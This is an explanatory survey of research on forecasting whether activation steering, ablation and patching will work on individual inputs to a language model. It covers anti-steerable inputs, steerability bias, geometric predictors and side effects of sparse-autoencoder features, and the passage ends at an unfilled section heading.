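# Predicting whether an internal intervention on a language model will succeed on a given input

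## What does it mean to predict that an internal intervention will succeed?

A language model processes text as a long series of numerical vectors, and anyone who has the model's weights can change those vectors while the model runs. Researchers call such a change, which leaves the weights unaltered, an internal intervention. People use interventions to try to make a model more honest, for example, or more likely to answer a test question correctly. The same intervention can work on one prompt, do nothing on another and backfire on a third. Predicting success means saying in advance which of these will happen for a given prompt.

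Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists steering, knowledge editing and monitoring among the ways mechanistic interpretability could support AI safety.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Layers then update these vectors in sequence. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations in this model, or about 13 million numbers. After the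 last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the activation; each adds something to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, gives the update for an activation x as:

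x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The activation is thus a running sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Editing works because a vector added at layer 13 reaches every later layer, as if an earlier layer had put it there. But the later layers are not linear, so what they do with the added vector depends on the rest of the sum, which differs from input to input.

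### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a vector to the stream:

edited activation = activation + strength × vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector from two words. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result while the model processed another prompt. In their example, the model normally continues "I hate you because" with an insult, but continues it with a declaration of love when the vector is added.

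A single pair gives a rough direction, so later methods average over many. The difference-of-means vector is the average activation on examples that show a behaviour, minus the average activation on examples that don't. In Braun's example for short-sightedness, a question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. Braun runs the model on the question twice, once with B filled in as the answer and once with A, and records the layer-13 activation at the answer letter each time. Subtracting A's activation from B's gives one difference, and averaging the differences over 250 such questions gives the vector. If B always marked the short-sighted option, the vector would partly encode the letter B, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomise which letter goes with which option.

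Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, also build vectors another way. They train a linear classifier, or probe, to separate the two groups of activations and use its weights as the vector. Even within one method, a name like "the honesty vector" doesn't specify which text or tokens the activations come from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors from the prompt alone, the prompt with an answer, and the answer alone, with the activation taken at the last token or averaged over the whole text. Studies also add the vector in different places. Tan and colleagues edit the last token at one layer, while Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, edit every token at every layer. A forecast applies to one complete setting of all these choices, including the steering strength.

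Ablation removes something instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning as an activation.

Activation patching overwrites an activation with one that the model computed on a different input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in" and swaps some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the logits move from Rome towards Paris, the swapped activations carry information about the landmark. Researchers can copy activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean one ("noising") to test what breaks a behaviour, or from a clean prompt into a corrupted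 one ("denoising") to test what restores it. If the right answer needs two components to work at once, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. A forecast that patching one of these components will change the answer can therefore be right for noising and wrong for denoising.

Mostly, people steer a model to change its behaviour, and ablate or patch parts of it to find out which ones produce that behaviour. So for an ablation or a patch, people usually need to predict how much it will disrupt or restore the behaviour.

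### What counts as success

Nobody can forecast success without first defining it, and the literature has at least three definitions that don't agree with one another.

The finest-grained one compares the logits of two answers. Call the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, minus the logit of the answer that doesn't, the logit difference. The effect of an edit on one input is:

effect = logit difference with the edit − logit difference without it

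The effect is positive if the edit moved the model the intended way and negative if it moved the model the opposite way, in which case the input is called anti-steerable. Suppose the short-sighted answer trails the patient one by 3 before the edit and by 1 after it. The effect is +2, which counts as a success by this definition even though the model still gives the patient answer. Tan and colleagues repeat the measurement at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a line, and call its slope the steerability. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the slope for a whole dataset as its measure of success.

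When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add to the residual stream, so their effects on the logit difference roughly add up, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that an edit that damages the model indiscriminately pushes all answers towards equal scores, which looks like an improvement if the model favoured the unwanted answer to begin with.

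Free text has no fixed pair of answers to compare, so researchers usually have another language model judge whether the intervention succeeded. In Fan and colleagues' work, the judge gives each response one of three labels. For the prompt "What is machine learning?" and the target concept "response contains emojis", a plain definition is under-steered, a coherent definition with emojis is successful, and a long string of emojis is over-steered. Because an intervention can be too strong as well as too weak, increasing its strength does not always help.

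Some prompts elicit the concept without any edit, and Fan and colleagues drop the cases where the unedited output already passes. For open-ended text, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) labels an output by whether the judge's score for the behaviour is above the midpoint of the scale, so an output can pass even if the edit contributed nothing. A predictor trained on such labels could score well partly by identifying prompts that never needed steering.

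On a task with known correct answers, success can simply mean that a wrong answer becomes right. Hedström and colleagues take this view, with tasks such as spam detection and multiple-choice exams, and sort every input into one of four transitions:

| Without the edit | With the edit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The edit failed to correct the error |
| Wrong | Right | The edit fixed the error |
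| Right | Wrong | The edit broke a correct answer |
| Right | Right | The edit did no harm and had nothing to fix |

They call it "oversteering" when an answer goes from right to wrong and "understeering" when a wrong answer stays wrong. These meanings differ from Fan and colleagues', because an answer can go from right to wrong and still be fluent.

The change in accuracy equals the share of inputs that the edit fixes minus the share that it breaks. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. An edit that fixes 15 answers and breaks 15 others leaves accuracy at 60%, and so does an edit with no effect. But with the first edit, a good enough predictor could keep the 15 gains and avoid the losses by choosing which inputs to edit.

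The table also separates three questions that people often merge: whether the unedited model will err, whether the edit will fix an error, and whether it will break a correct answer. The first determines which half of the table an input falls in. The second applies only to inputs the unedited model gets wrong, and the third only to those it gets right. A need detector addresses only the first. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) describes a classifier that uses activations from the prompt to predict whether the unedited model will fail, and allows the edit only if it predicts failure. This is a sensible precaution because edits can spoil correct answers, but correctly predicting a failure doesn't establish that the edit will fix it.

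On a question with two options, the same edit can succeed under one definition and not under another. If the correct answer trails by 3, an edit must shift the logit difference by more than 3 to correct the model's answer. A shift of 2 is a clear success under the first definition but a wrong-to-wrong under the third. If the correct answer trails by only 0.1, a shift of 0.2 is enough. To forecast a correction, a predictor therefore needs to capture both how far the edit will shift the logit difference and how far the correct answer trailed before the edit.

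### Who or what the forecast is about, and when someone makes it

Some forecasts predict whether a steering vector for a whole concept or behaviour will work on average. Braun bases this prediction on the training examples, for instance on whether their activation differences point the same way. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) also makes forecasts about whole behaviours, but considers them in pairs. It separates how much steering one behaviour will change the other from whether it will amplify or suppress it. Other forecasts are about a layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* uses the geometry of the activations to choose which layer to steer, which reduces the search over settings.

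A forecast can also be about a feature, which is a direction in activation space that represents some property of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Braun describes a method that predicts which of these features a given steering vector will activate. The narrowest forecast is about whether a particular edit will succeed on a single prompt.

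The information available to a predictor depends on when it makes the forecast. Before the model has run on the input, the predictor has only the prompt's text, the vector, and what was learned from the training examples. After one unedited pass, it can also use the prompt's activations and how strongly the model already favors one answer over another. Fan and colleagues make their forecast slightly later, after generating up to six tokens with the edit switched on. They run the same tokens through the unedited model and compare the two sets of hidden states. Because the text is identical in both passes, any difference comes from the edit. However, the edit has already begun to act by then, so a system that decides against it has to discard those tokens. *Sweep Less, Steer More* also proposes a test for individual outputs, but it runs the unedited model over the finished response, so it checks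 the result rather than forecasting it.

Predicting success on a single input matters because a system overseeing a model must decide whether to intervene on a particular prompt, and a steering vector that helps on average may still do harm on that one. How much the effects vary between inputs is an empirical question.

It is also the hardest level, because a forecast for one input has to account for peculiarities that average out over hundreds of inputs. The vector is the same every time, so it can't by itself explain why the edit works on one prompt and not another. Braun lists some possible reasons: the strength needed may differ between inputs, the direction that represents the behaviour may shift with context, or the edit may push an activation outside the range that later layers received in training. If the model samples its tokens at random, the same edit on the same prompt can succeed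 once and fail the next time, so the best possible forecast is a probability.

Evidence of single-input prediction has to come from comparing inputs that received the same edit. If a test mixes a concept for which edits usually succeed with one for which they usually fail, a predictor can get many cases right by recognising the concept and ignoring the prompt, even though it can't distinguish between prompts within either concept.

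### Ranking cases and stating probabilities

A predictor can rank inputs well but give inaccurate probabilities. Ranking, or discrimination, means giving successes higher scores than failures. A common measure is the AUROC, which Braun explains as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that assigns 90% to every edit that will succeed and 80% to every edit that will fail has an AUROC of 1, but its probabilities are badly wrong because none of the cases at 80% succeed. Calibration means that the probabilities match how often edits succeed, so about 70% of the cases given 70% should succeed. A predictor that assigns the overall success rate to every input is calibrated but can't rank them. Ranking is enough to choose the most promising tenth of inputs to edit, but a rule such as "edit only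 if the chance of success exceeds 70%" requires calibrated probabilities.

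## How much does the effect of one intervention vary between inputs?

Early papers on steering vectors reported average effects. Tan and colleagues first reported how the effect varies between inputs, and they found that a vector with a positive average effect can still shift the model's behavior the wrong way on many inputs.

### Results for individual inputs

Most of the 40 datasets that Tan and colleagues used come from the Model-Written Evaluations, questions that a language model wrote to test for traits such as short-sightedness, narcissism or willingness to accept new goals. Each question has two possible answers. For each dataset, they built a vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose settings and tested the vector on the remaining half. They did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They then fitted the steerability line to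 each test question separately, which gave them a distribution of slopes for each behaviour.

The slopes varied widely for every behaviour and always included negative values. Where the vector worked well, as for willingness to accept a neutral change of goals, the slopes formed one broad cluster around a positive value. Where it worked poorly, as for short-sightedness, they more often formed two clusters far apart, sometimes with one below zero. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. When the average slope in such a dataset is near zero, few inputs have slopes close to that average. Two distinct clusters also suggest that some property of the inputs separates them, which a predictor might be able to detect.

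Datasets that steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77), and datasets whose slopes varied widely in one model tended to show the same in the other, though less consistently (0.47). When Tan and colleagues added a sentence such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the prompt, vectors built without that sentence still worked, but somewhat less well on average.

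### Seven ways to build the vector

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vectors were unreliable because the training prompts were too crude. They varied whether the prompt ends with an answer already filled in, whether it starts with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it includes five worked examples. They could use only seven of the eight combinations, because prompts with none of these features provide no contrast to build a vector from.

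For each combination of seven prompt types and 36 datasets, a vector was built from 250 questions and tested on 500 others, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. All seven prompt types raised the logit difference on average, and none clearly did better than the others. But the logit difference fell on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the prompt type. For individual datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

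Braun's thesis breaks these figures down further and shows that some questions move the wrong way even for behaviours that can generally be steered. On the six most steerable datasets, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the prompt type, but 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

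In the thesis, largely the same behaviours are easy to steer with all seven types of vector, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Which questions are easy to steer depends much more on the type. On single questions, the effects of vectors built from worked examples alone correlate negatively with those of many other types. The cosine similarity between vectors of different types ranges from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 that they are perpendicular.

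An input is therefore anti-steerable only with respect to a particular vector. A success predictor trained on one vector's results may be wrong about another vector for the same behaviour. If two vectors fail on different inputs, a system could in principle choose between them for each input.

These percentages come from multiple-choice questions and one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, so they may not hold for current models or for free text. The explanations for the variation are more likely to carry over than the percentages.

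### Spurious features of the prompt

Tan and colleagues looked for superficial features that might explain the anti-steerable inputs. They checked whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B and, in datasets with yes-or-no answers, whether it was "Yes" or "No". Although the training data was balanced on both features, the vector often worked much better for one option than for the other, a difference they call steerability bias. The favoured letter varied by dataset, with B favoured for willingness to accept neutral goals and A for awareness of being a language model. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No".

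Steerability bias concerns how far the edit moves the model, whereas the familiar tendency of language models to prefer, say, the first option is already present without the edit. Subtracting the unedited logit difference from the edited one removes this ordinary preference but not steerability bias.

Such a bias can produce anti-steerable inputs. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference by promoting the behaviour, and also pushes the model towards the letter A by 2. The total effect is 1 + 2 = +3 when A marks the behaviour and 1 − 2 = −1 when B does. If each letter marks the behaviour on half of the inputs, the average effect is +1, which looks like a modest success even though half of the inputs are anti-steerable.

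The two features explained much of the variance in the slopes in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. In the former, a predictor could do well just by checking which letter marks the behaviour, but it would be useless for free text, which has no answer letters. Studies that predict success on individual multiple-choice inputs should therefore report how well the letter alone predicts it.

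### No single direction for the behaviour

Braun argues that steerability bias is one instance of a more general problem. An averaged vector represents the examples well only if their activation differences point in roughly the same direction. If honesty corresponds to one direction in questions about facts and another in questions about the model itself, the average lies between the two and may represent neither well. Behaviours whose training examples have more closely aligned activation differences steer more reliably, although Braun notes that this is a correlation and that both could have a common cause.

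Braun finds little support for the alternative explanation that the direction is fine but inputs need different steering strengths. Relative to their average, the lengths of the activation differences vary about as much in datasets where steering works well as in datasets where it works badly.

Choosing a strength for each prompt doesn't remove the failures either. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) compare the steering vector with a vector for the prompt's concept, use the similarity to decide which strengths to sample, and measure the effect of each sampled strength. They report that the logit difference improved on over 77% of prompts, so it did not improve on up to 23%. This is roughly what one would expect if some inputs need a different direction, because when adding a vector lowers the logit difference, adding more of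 the vector usually lowers the difference further.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. For each of 20 concepts, such as apathy or a fixation on cooking, they combined five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences. This design separates variation between instruction pairs from variation between questions. For some concepts, the five pairs gave similar directions on any given question, but the shared direction rotated from question to question. Concepts with more of this rotation tended to steer less well, even at the best layer and strength found by a search (a correlation of −0.46).

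Robertson and colleagues are nevertheless fairly optimistic. They think much of the apparent unreliability comes from testing every concept at the same layer and strength, when a good setting often exists but takes many trials to find. This is a plausible explanation for differences between concepts, although when Tan and colleagues repeated their search over layers for the worst datasets, they found almost the same best layers as before. It explains much less of the difference between inputs, because even the best setting applies the same vector to every question.

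### Recovery during generation

A model writing a longer text can also return to the original task after an intervention has pushed it off topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. They gave five models 38 prompts that ask for an explanation and steered each response with an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder, such as a feature for cooking terms in an answer about organising closets. They set each feature's strength so that the first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100 on average, as judged by another language model.

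In one response, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the steering stayed on throughout. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of its responses, compared with less than 1% for the other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. With only five models, McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference.

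To find features involved in the recovery, they compared activations on matched and shuffled pairs of prompts and responses, and picked out 26 features. Ablating these cut the share of responses with repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce successful recovery. About half of the 26 features are more active when the text is on topic, so they are not all detectors of off-topic text.

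Two further experiments suggest what drives the recovery. In the first, the researchers copied the off-topic opening of a steered response into a run without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved in about 95% of those. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and improved in about half of those. Off-topic text in the context is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model doesn't detect the steering itself.

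The second experiment examined text written after the restart. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when they had no text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 in the model's own text after a correction. The on-topic context accounts for roughly half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5, and the rest is unexplained.

Recovery of this kind can't explain the anti-steerable inputs in the multiple-choice studies, because those studies measure the scores for a single answer token before the model has written anything. In free text, recovery may be more common than the 3.8% figure suggests, because the judge counted only explicit restarts and would miss a return to the topic that the model didn't announce. Compensation by later layers after an ablation is a separate effect. The steering here was irrelevant to the prompt by design, and McKenzie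 and colleagues leave open whether models also recover from steering towards honesty or harmful content. Restarts are hard to forecast because they depend on what the model has already written, which the prompt alone can't fully determine.

### Input, chance or measurement

In the multiple-choice studies, almost none of the variation in effect is due to chance. The logit difference comes from a single pass through the model without sampling tokens, so the same prompt and vector give the same result each time. The choice of training questions also makes little difference, since Braun finds that vectors from different random draws of 200 to 500 questions have cosine similarities above 0.99. The variation therefore comes from differences between the inputs, if the answer letter counts as part of the input.

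How bad the spread looks depends on the measure, though. An input counts as anti-steerable if steering lowers its logit difference at all, whether by 0.01 or by 3. The finding that about a third of inputs are anti-steerable therefore doesn't mean that steering made a third of the answers worse.

Free text is harder to interpret because the model usually samples its tokens. Suppose steering succeeds in 70% of responses. Perhaps every prompt has a 70% chance of success, or perhaps 70% of prompts always succeed and the rest always fail. In the first case no predictor can rank the prompts, and in the second a perfect predictor is possible. If success is 1 and failure is 0, the variance of the outcomes splits into two parts:

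total variance = variance of the success probability between prompts + average variance within a prompt

The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both cases. All of it lies within prompts in the first case and between prompts in the second. A test with one response per prompt can't distinguish the two cases, but a test with two can, because both responses to a prompt would have the same outcome 58% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

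No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this split for steering outcomes. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) comes fairly close by dividing the variance of its scores into variance between and within concepts. But it samples only one response to each of its ten prompts per concept, so the within-concept variance mixes differences between prompts with chance differences between responses. Robertson and colleagues separate the effect of the question from that of the instructions' wording, but they do this for the direction of the activation differences, not for whether steering succeeds.

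Judging errors also add variation. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judging prompt, meant to also catch silent recoveries, and checked it against a human rater. Responses that the judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery averaged 3.3 from the human, so the researchers left this judge out of their results. In a dataset with one response and one judgement per prompt, such errors look the same as real differences between inputs.

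Nobody will know how accurate a forecast for free text can be until someone repeats both the sampling and the judging for each prompt. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 may not be using some relevant information in the prompts, or it may already be close to the highest AUROC possible.

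## Can success be forecast from the geometry of the activations?

A steering vector is built from two sets of activations, one from examples with the behaviour and one from examples without it. Several studies have found that the arrangement of these sets predicts fairly well which concepts can be steered. These forecasts take little compute because they don't require running the edited model on the concept first. But each forecast is a single score for a whole concept, layer or feature, so it is the same for every input.

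### Separation along the steering direction

Projecting an activation onto the line through the two group averages gives its position along the steering direction. The discriminability index, written d′, compares the distance between the two groups on this line with their spread:

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ × (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

Suppose four positive examples lie at 4, 4, 6 and 6, and four negative ones at 1, 1, 3 and 3. The means are 5 and 2 and both variances are 1, so d′ = 3/1 = 3. For another behaviour, the positives lie at 2, 2, 8 and 8 and the negatives at −1, −1, 5 and 5. The means are still 5 and 2, but both variances are 9, so d′ = 3/3 = 1.

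At strength 1, the steering vector moves every activation up by 3 for both behaviours. For the first behaviour, this moves a negative example from 1 to 4, higher than every unedited negative. For the second, it moves one from −1 to 2, but half of the unedited negatives are higher than 2. Position on the line is a weaker sign of the second behaviour, so the same shift is less likely to produce it.

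A related measure is the average cosine similarity between the individual training differences and the steering vector. In the 36 datasets that Braun and colleagues studied, higher values of both measures predicted larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The two groups of activations were fully separate in the datasets that steered best and overlapped in those that steered worst. Training differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which leaves a short steering vector. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

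The direction along which the two groups separate matters. Even for behaviours that steered badly, Braun used standard linear classifiers to find other directions along which the groups barely overlapped. The d′ along these directions was still lower than for behaviours that steered well, but checking only whether a classifier could separate the groups would not have identified the behaviours that steered badly.

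High agreement can also be misleading. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts, the training differences agreed much more closely, but the vectors steered no better on average. Presumably the instruction adds a similar component to every difference, whether or not that component helps with steering. Comparing behaviours by agreement is therefore fair only if their vectors come from the same kind of prompt.

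Braun tested one layer of one model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* covers six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, many layers, and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the two groups. Unlike d′, this ratio counts the spread in every direction. Its correlation with steerability ranges from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models.

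Some of this correlation could come from confounders, such as certain layers having both high ratios and high steerability. The researchers therefore subtracted what the layer alone predicts from both quantities, and the remainders still had a correlation of 0.74 across all models. Subtracting what the dataset predicts also left 0.74, although the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the cases, fell to 0.56. Vector length could also be a confounder, because a longer vector changes the activations more at the same strength. On the persona datasets, the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, except in one model.

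To test an explanation, the researchers built steering vectors from artificial activations that contained a known feature direction plus noise from other features. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how near each vector came to the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). So poor separation may mean that the training examples failed to recover the behaviour's direction. But the artificial data were designed to contain a single true direction, and Braun suspects that the behaviours that steer badly don't have one.

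### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Later layers may not use a direction even if it separates the examples perfectly. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained classifiers that recognised the target concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. For sequences such as days and months, steering at the layer where the classifier did best raised the probability of the target word by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

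Billa's alternative, the Linear Accessibility Profile, uses the model's own output step in place of a trained classifier. The unembedding matrix, which converts the last layer's activation into logits, also fits the activations of earlier layers, and applying it there is known as the logit lens. The main score takes four steps:

1. Run the unedited model on prompts with a known one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and save the activation at every layer.
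2. Apply the model's final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to each saved activation.
3. For each layer, calculate the share of prompts on which the correct token gets the highest logit. This is the layer's linear accuracy.
4. Take the highest linear accuracy at any layer as the concept's score, and steer at that layer.

For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, linear accuracy stayed below 1% up to layer 20, then reached 26% at layer 21 and 69% at layer 23. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had almost no effect on any of the five concepts in this part of the study.

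Billa explains the link to steering with an approximation. If the step from activation to logits is roughly linear, then

logits(activation + vector) ≈ logits(activation) + logits(vector)

so the vector raises the target token's probability if the unembedding matrix, applied to the vector itself, gives that token a high logit. The approximation ignores the layers in between, which may be why the method picks late layers.

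The profile also includes the accuracy of a small neural network that Billa trains to correct each activation before the unembedding step, and a measure of how strongly small random changes to the activation alter the output. Combining linear accuracy with the network's accuracy gives three regimes. If even the network can't recover the answer, the concept isn't yet present at that layer, and Billa expects no steering method to work. If the network succeeds but linear accuracy is low, the information is present in a form that a difference-of-means vector can't use. Billa suggests sparse-autoencoder features for this regime but hasn't tested them there. If linear accuracy is high, a difference-of-means vector should work.

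To compare concepts fairly, Billa built families of prompts with the same format and two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia. Billa obtained steering results for 24 of the families. The rank correlation between a family's score and the largest increase in the target token's probability was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Scores from the smaller Qwen-1.5B also predicted the effects on Llama-8B, with a correlation of 0.85.

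These figures are somewhat inflated by the many families that score near zero and, as expected, don't steer. Among families scoring above 0.1, the correlation drops to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. It stays between 0.84 and 0.93 on the two Qwen models and Llama-8B, though with only 10 to 14 families each. On Gemma, the score is therefore better for ruling out concepts that won't steer than for ranking the rest. The prediction fails for the even-or-odd family, which has a score of 0.27 but an increase of less than 0.01. Its steering vector doesn't point toward the word "odd", which ranks below 13,000th in the vocabulary when Billa applies the unembedding matrix to the vector.

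The matched format also matters. Across the original five concepts, which differ in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The concepts people want to steer in practice will usually differ in these ways. Many of them, such as honesty, also have no single correct token, so the score would need adapting for them.

### Geometry with and without labels

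All of these predictors require someone to label which examples show the behaviour or which token is correct. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, tested whether a more general property, the stability of a model's geometry, could serve as a predictor instead. The unlabelled version of this measure splits the activation dimensions into two random halves and checks whether the same pairs of sentences are close together in both. The labelled version checks whether sentences with the same label are closer together than sentences with different labels.

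Raju compared up to 69 models that turn sentences into vectors. To steer each model, Raju trained a classifier on its vectors, shifted the vectors along the classifier's direction, and recorded how far the classifier's accuracy fell. The labelled measure had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.97 with this fall. The unlabelled measure had a correlation of 0.77 on artificial sentences about sentiment, but only 0.10 on real film reviews. Sentiment was the main thing that varied in the artificial sentences, so any consistent geometry mostly reflected sentiment. Real reviews vary in many other ways, and a model can represent those consistently while representing sentiment poorly.

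The contrast is more informative than the high correlations. No model generated any text, and both the labelled measure and the outcome depend on how well the classes separate. If a classifier starts with low accuracy, its accuracy also cannot fall far. On the task with the highest correlation, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the chosen direction reduced accuracy only 1.3 times as much as random directions did, so the effect that the measure predicts there may have little to do with steering towards a particular concept. An older measure of class separation, the Fisher discriminant, did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95, although the labelled measure kept some predictive value after Raju controlled for the Fisher discriminant.

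### Side effects of sparse-autoencoder features

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has a decoder direction, which the autoencoder uses to write the feature back into the activation and which can also serve as a steering vector. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so a forecast could save a lot of testing. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict how cleanly a feature steers. Duan tested 300 features in each of four settings (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B), adding each feature's decoder direction at the last token of various Wikipedia passages.

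Duan measured two outcomes. Effect stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in logits on each passage and the average change over all passages. It is high when the feature has a similar effect on every passage. Collateral spread is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than a small threshold, and the screening test divides this number by the size of the change in logits. A feature can have a stable effect with little collateral spread and still not produce a behaviour that anyone wants.

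The predictors, which come from the autoencoder and from unedited runs, include how crowded the feature's decoder direction is by similar directions, which other features tend to be active at the same time, and the feature's direct effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix. A regression on these predictors, leaving out how strongly the feature activates, had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the collateral count on features it wasn't fitted to. These correlations were well above those Duan got from how often a feature activates, though the gain was smallest for Gemma. The method reduces testing but doesn't eliminate it, because fitting the regression requires first steering a few hundred other features in the same model.

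The best single predictor differed by model. Decoder crowding best predicted collateral spread in GPT-2-small (a correlation of 0.47), while the direct effect on the logits best predicted it in Pythia (0.39) and Llama (0.46). In Gemma, the strongest correlation was between stability and the length of the vector that the autoencoder uses to detect the feature (0.35). A rule of thumb learned on one model, such as "avoid crowded features", may therefore fail on another.

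Duan then tried the forecasts as a selection rule. The regression ranked features it hadn't seen, and Duan compared 25 to 32 features from the clean end of the ranking with as many from the messy end, on new passages. The groups had similar predicted effect sizes, so that weak features wouldn't win just by doing little. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference:

| Setting | Stability, clean vs messy (higher is better) | Collateral per unit of effect, clean vs messy (lower is better) |
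|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 vs 0.538* | 3.49 vs 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803* | 0.68 vs 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.433 vs 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.209 vs 0.281* |

Only GPT-2-small, the oldest of the four models, improved on both outcomes. In Llama, selection reduced collateral by about a quarter, which could be useful, but in Gemma it reduced collateral by only about 4%. The benefit also depends on the autoencoder. When Duan repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary four times as large, the regression still beat the simple baselines, but selection improved stability instead of collateral. Even the "clean" features in Llama had a stability of only 0.22, so their effect on any one passage mostly differed from their average effect.

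Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, studied the smallest steering strength at which a feature makes a model refuse 10 percentage points more of 100 safety-related prompts. Features with crowded decoder directions tended to need less strength. The strongest correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55, at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, but on Llama-3.1-8B it was no stronger than −0.27. On Qwen3-8B the sign reversed. Features that never reached the 10-point increase tended to be more crowded, and among those that did reach it, there was no relationship between crowding and required strength.

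Predictions of the actual strength were hardly better than guessing the average. This may be partly due to measurement, because the study tried only eight strengths and its keyword search missed over 40% of refusals. However, the researchers had already discarded features that barely changed the output when steered, so the forecast relied partly on steered runs. It might do worse or better on an unfiltered set.

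Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones, which helps if the neighbouring features also promote refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction. The same overlap would explain why crowded features had more collateral effects in Duan's GPT-2 experiment. If so, the easiest features to steer may be among those with the most collateral effects, but neither study measured both on the same features.

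### From concepts to single inputs

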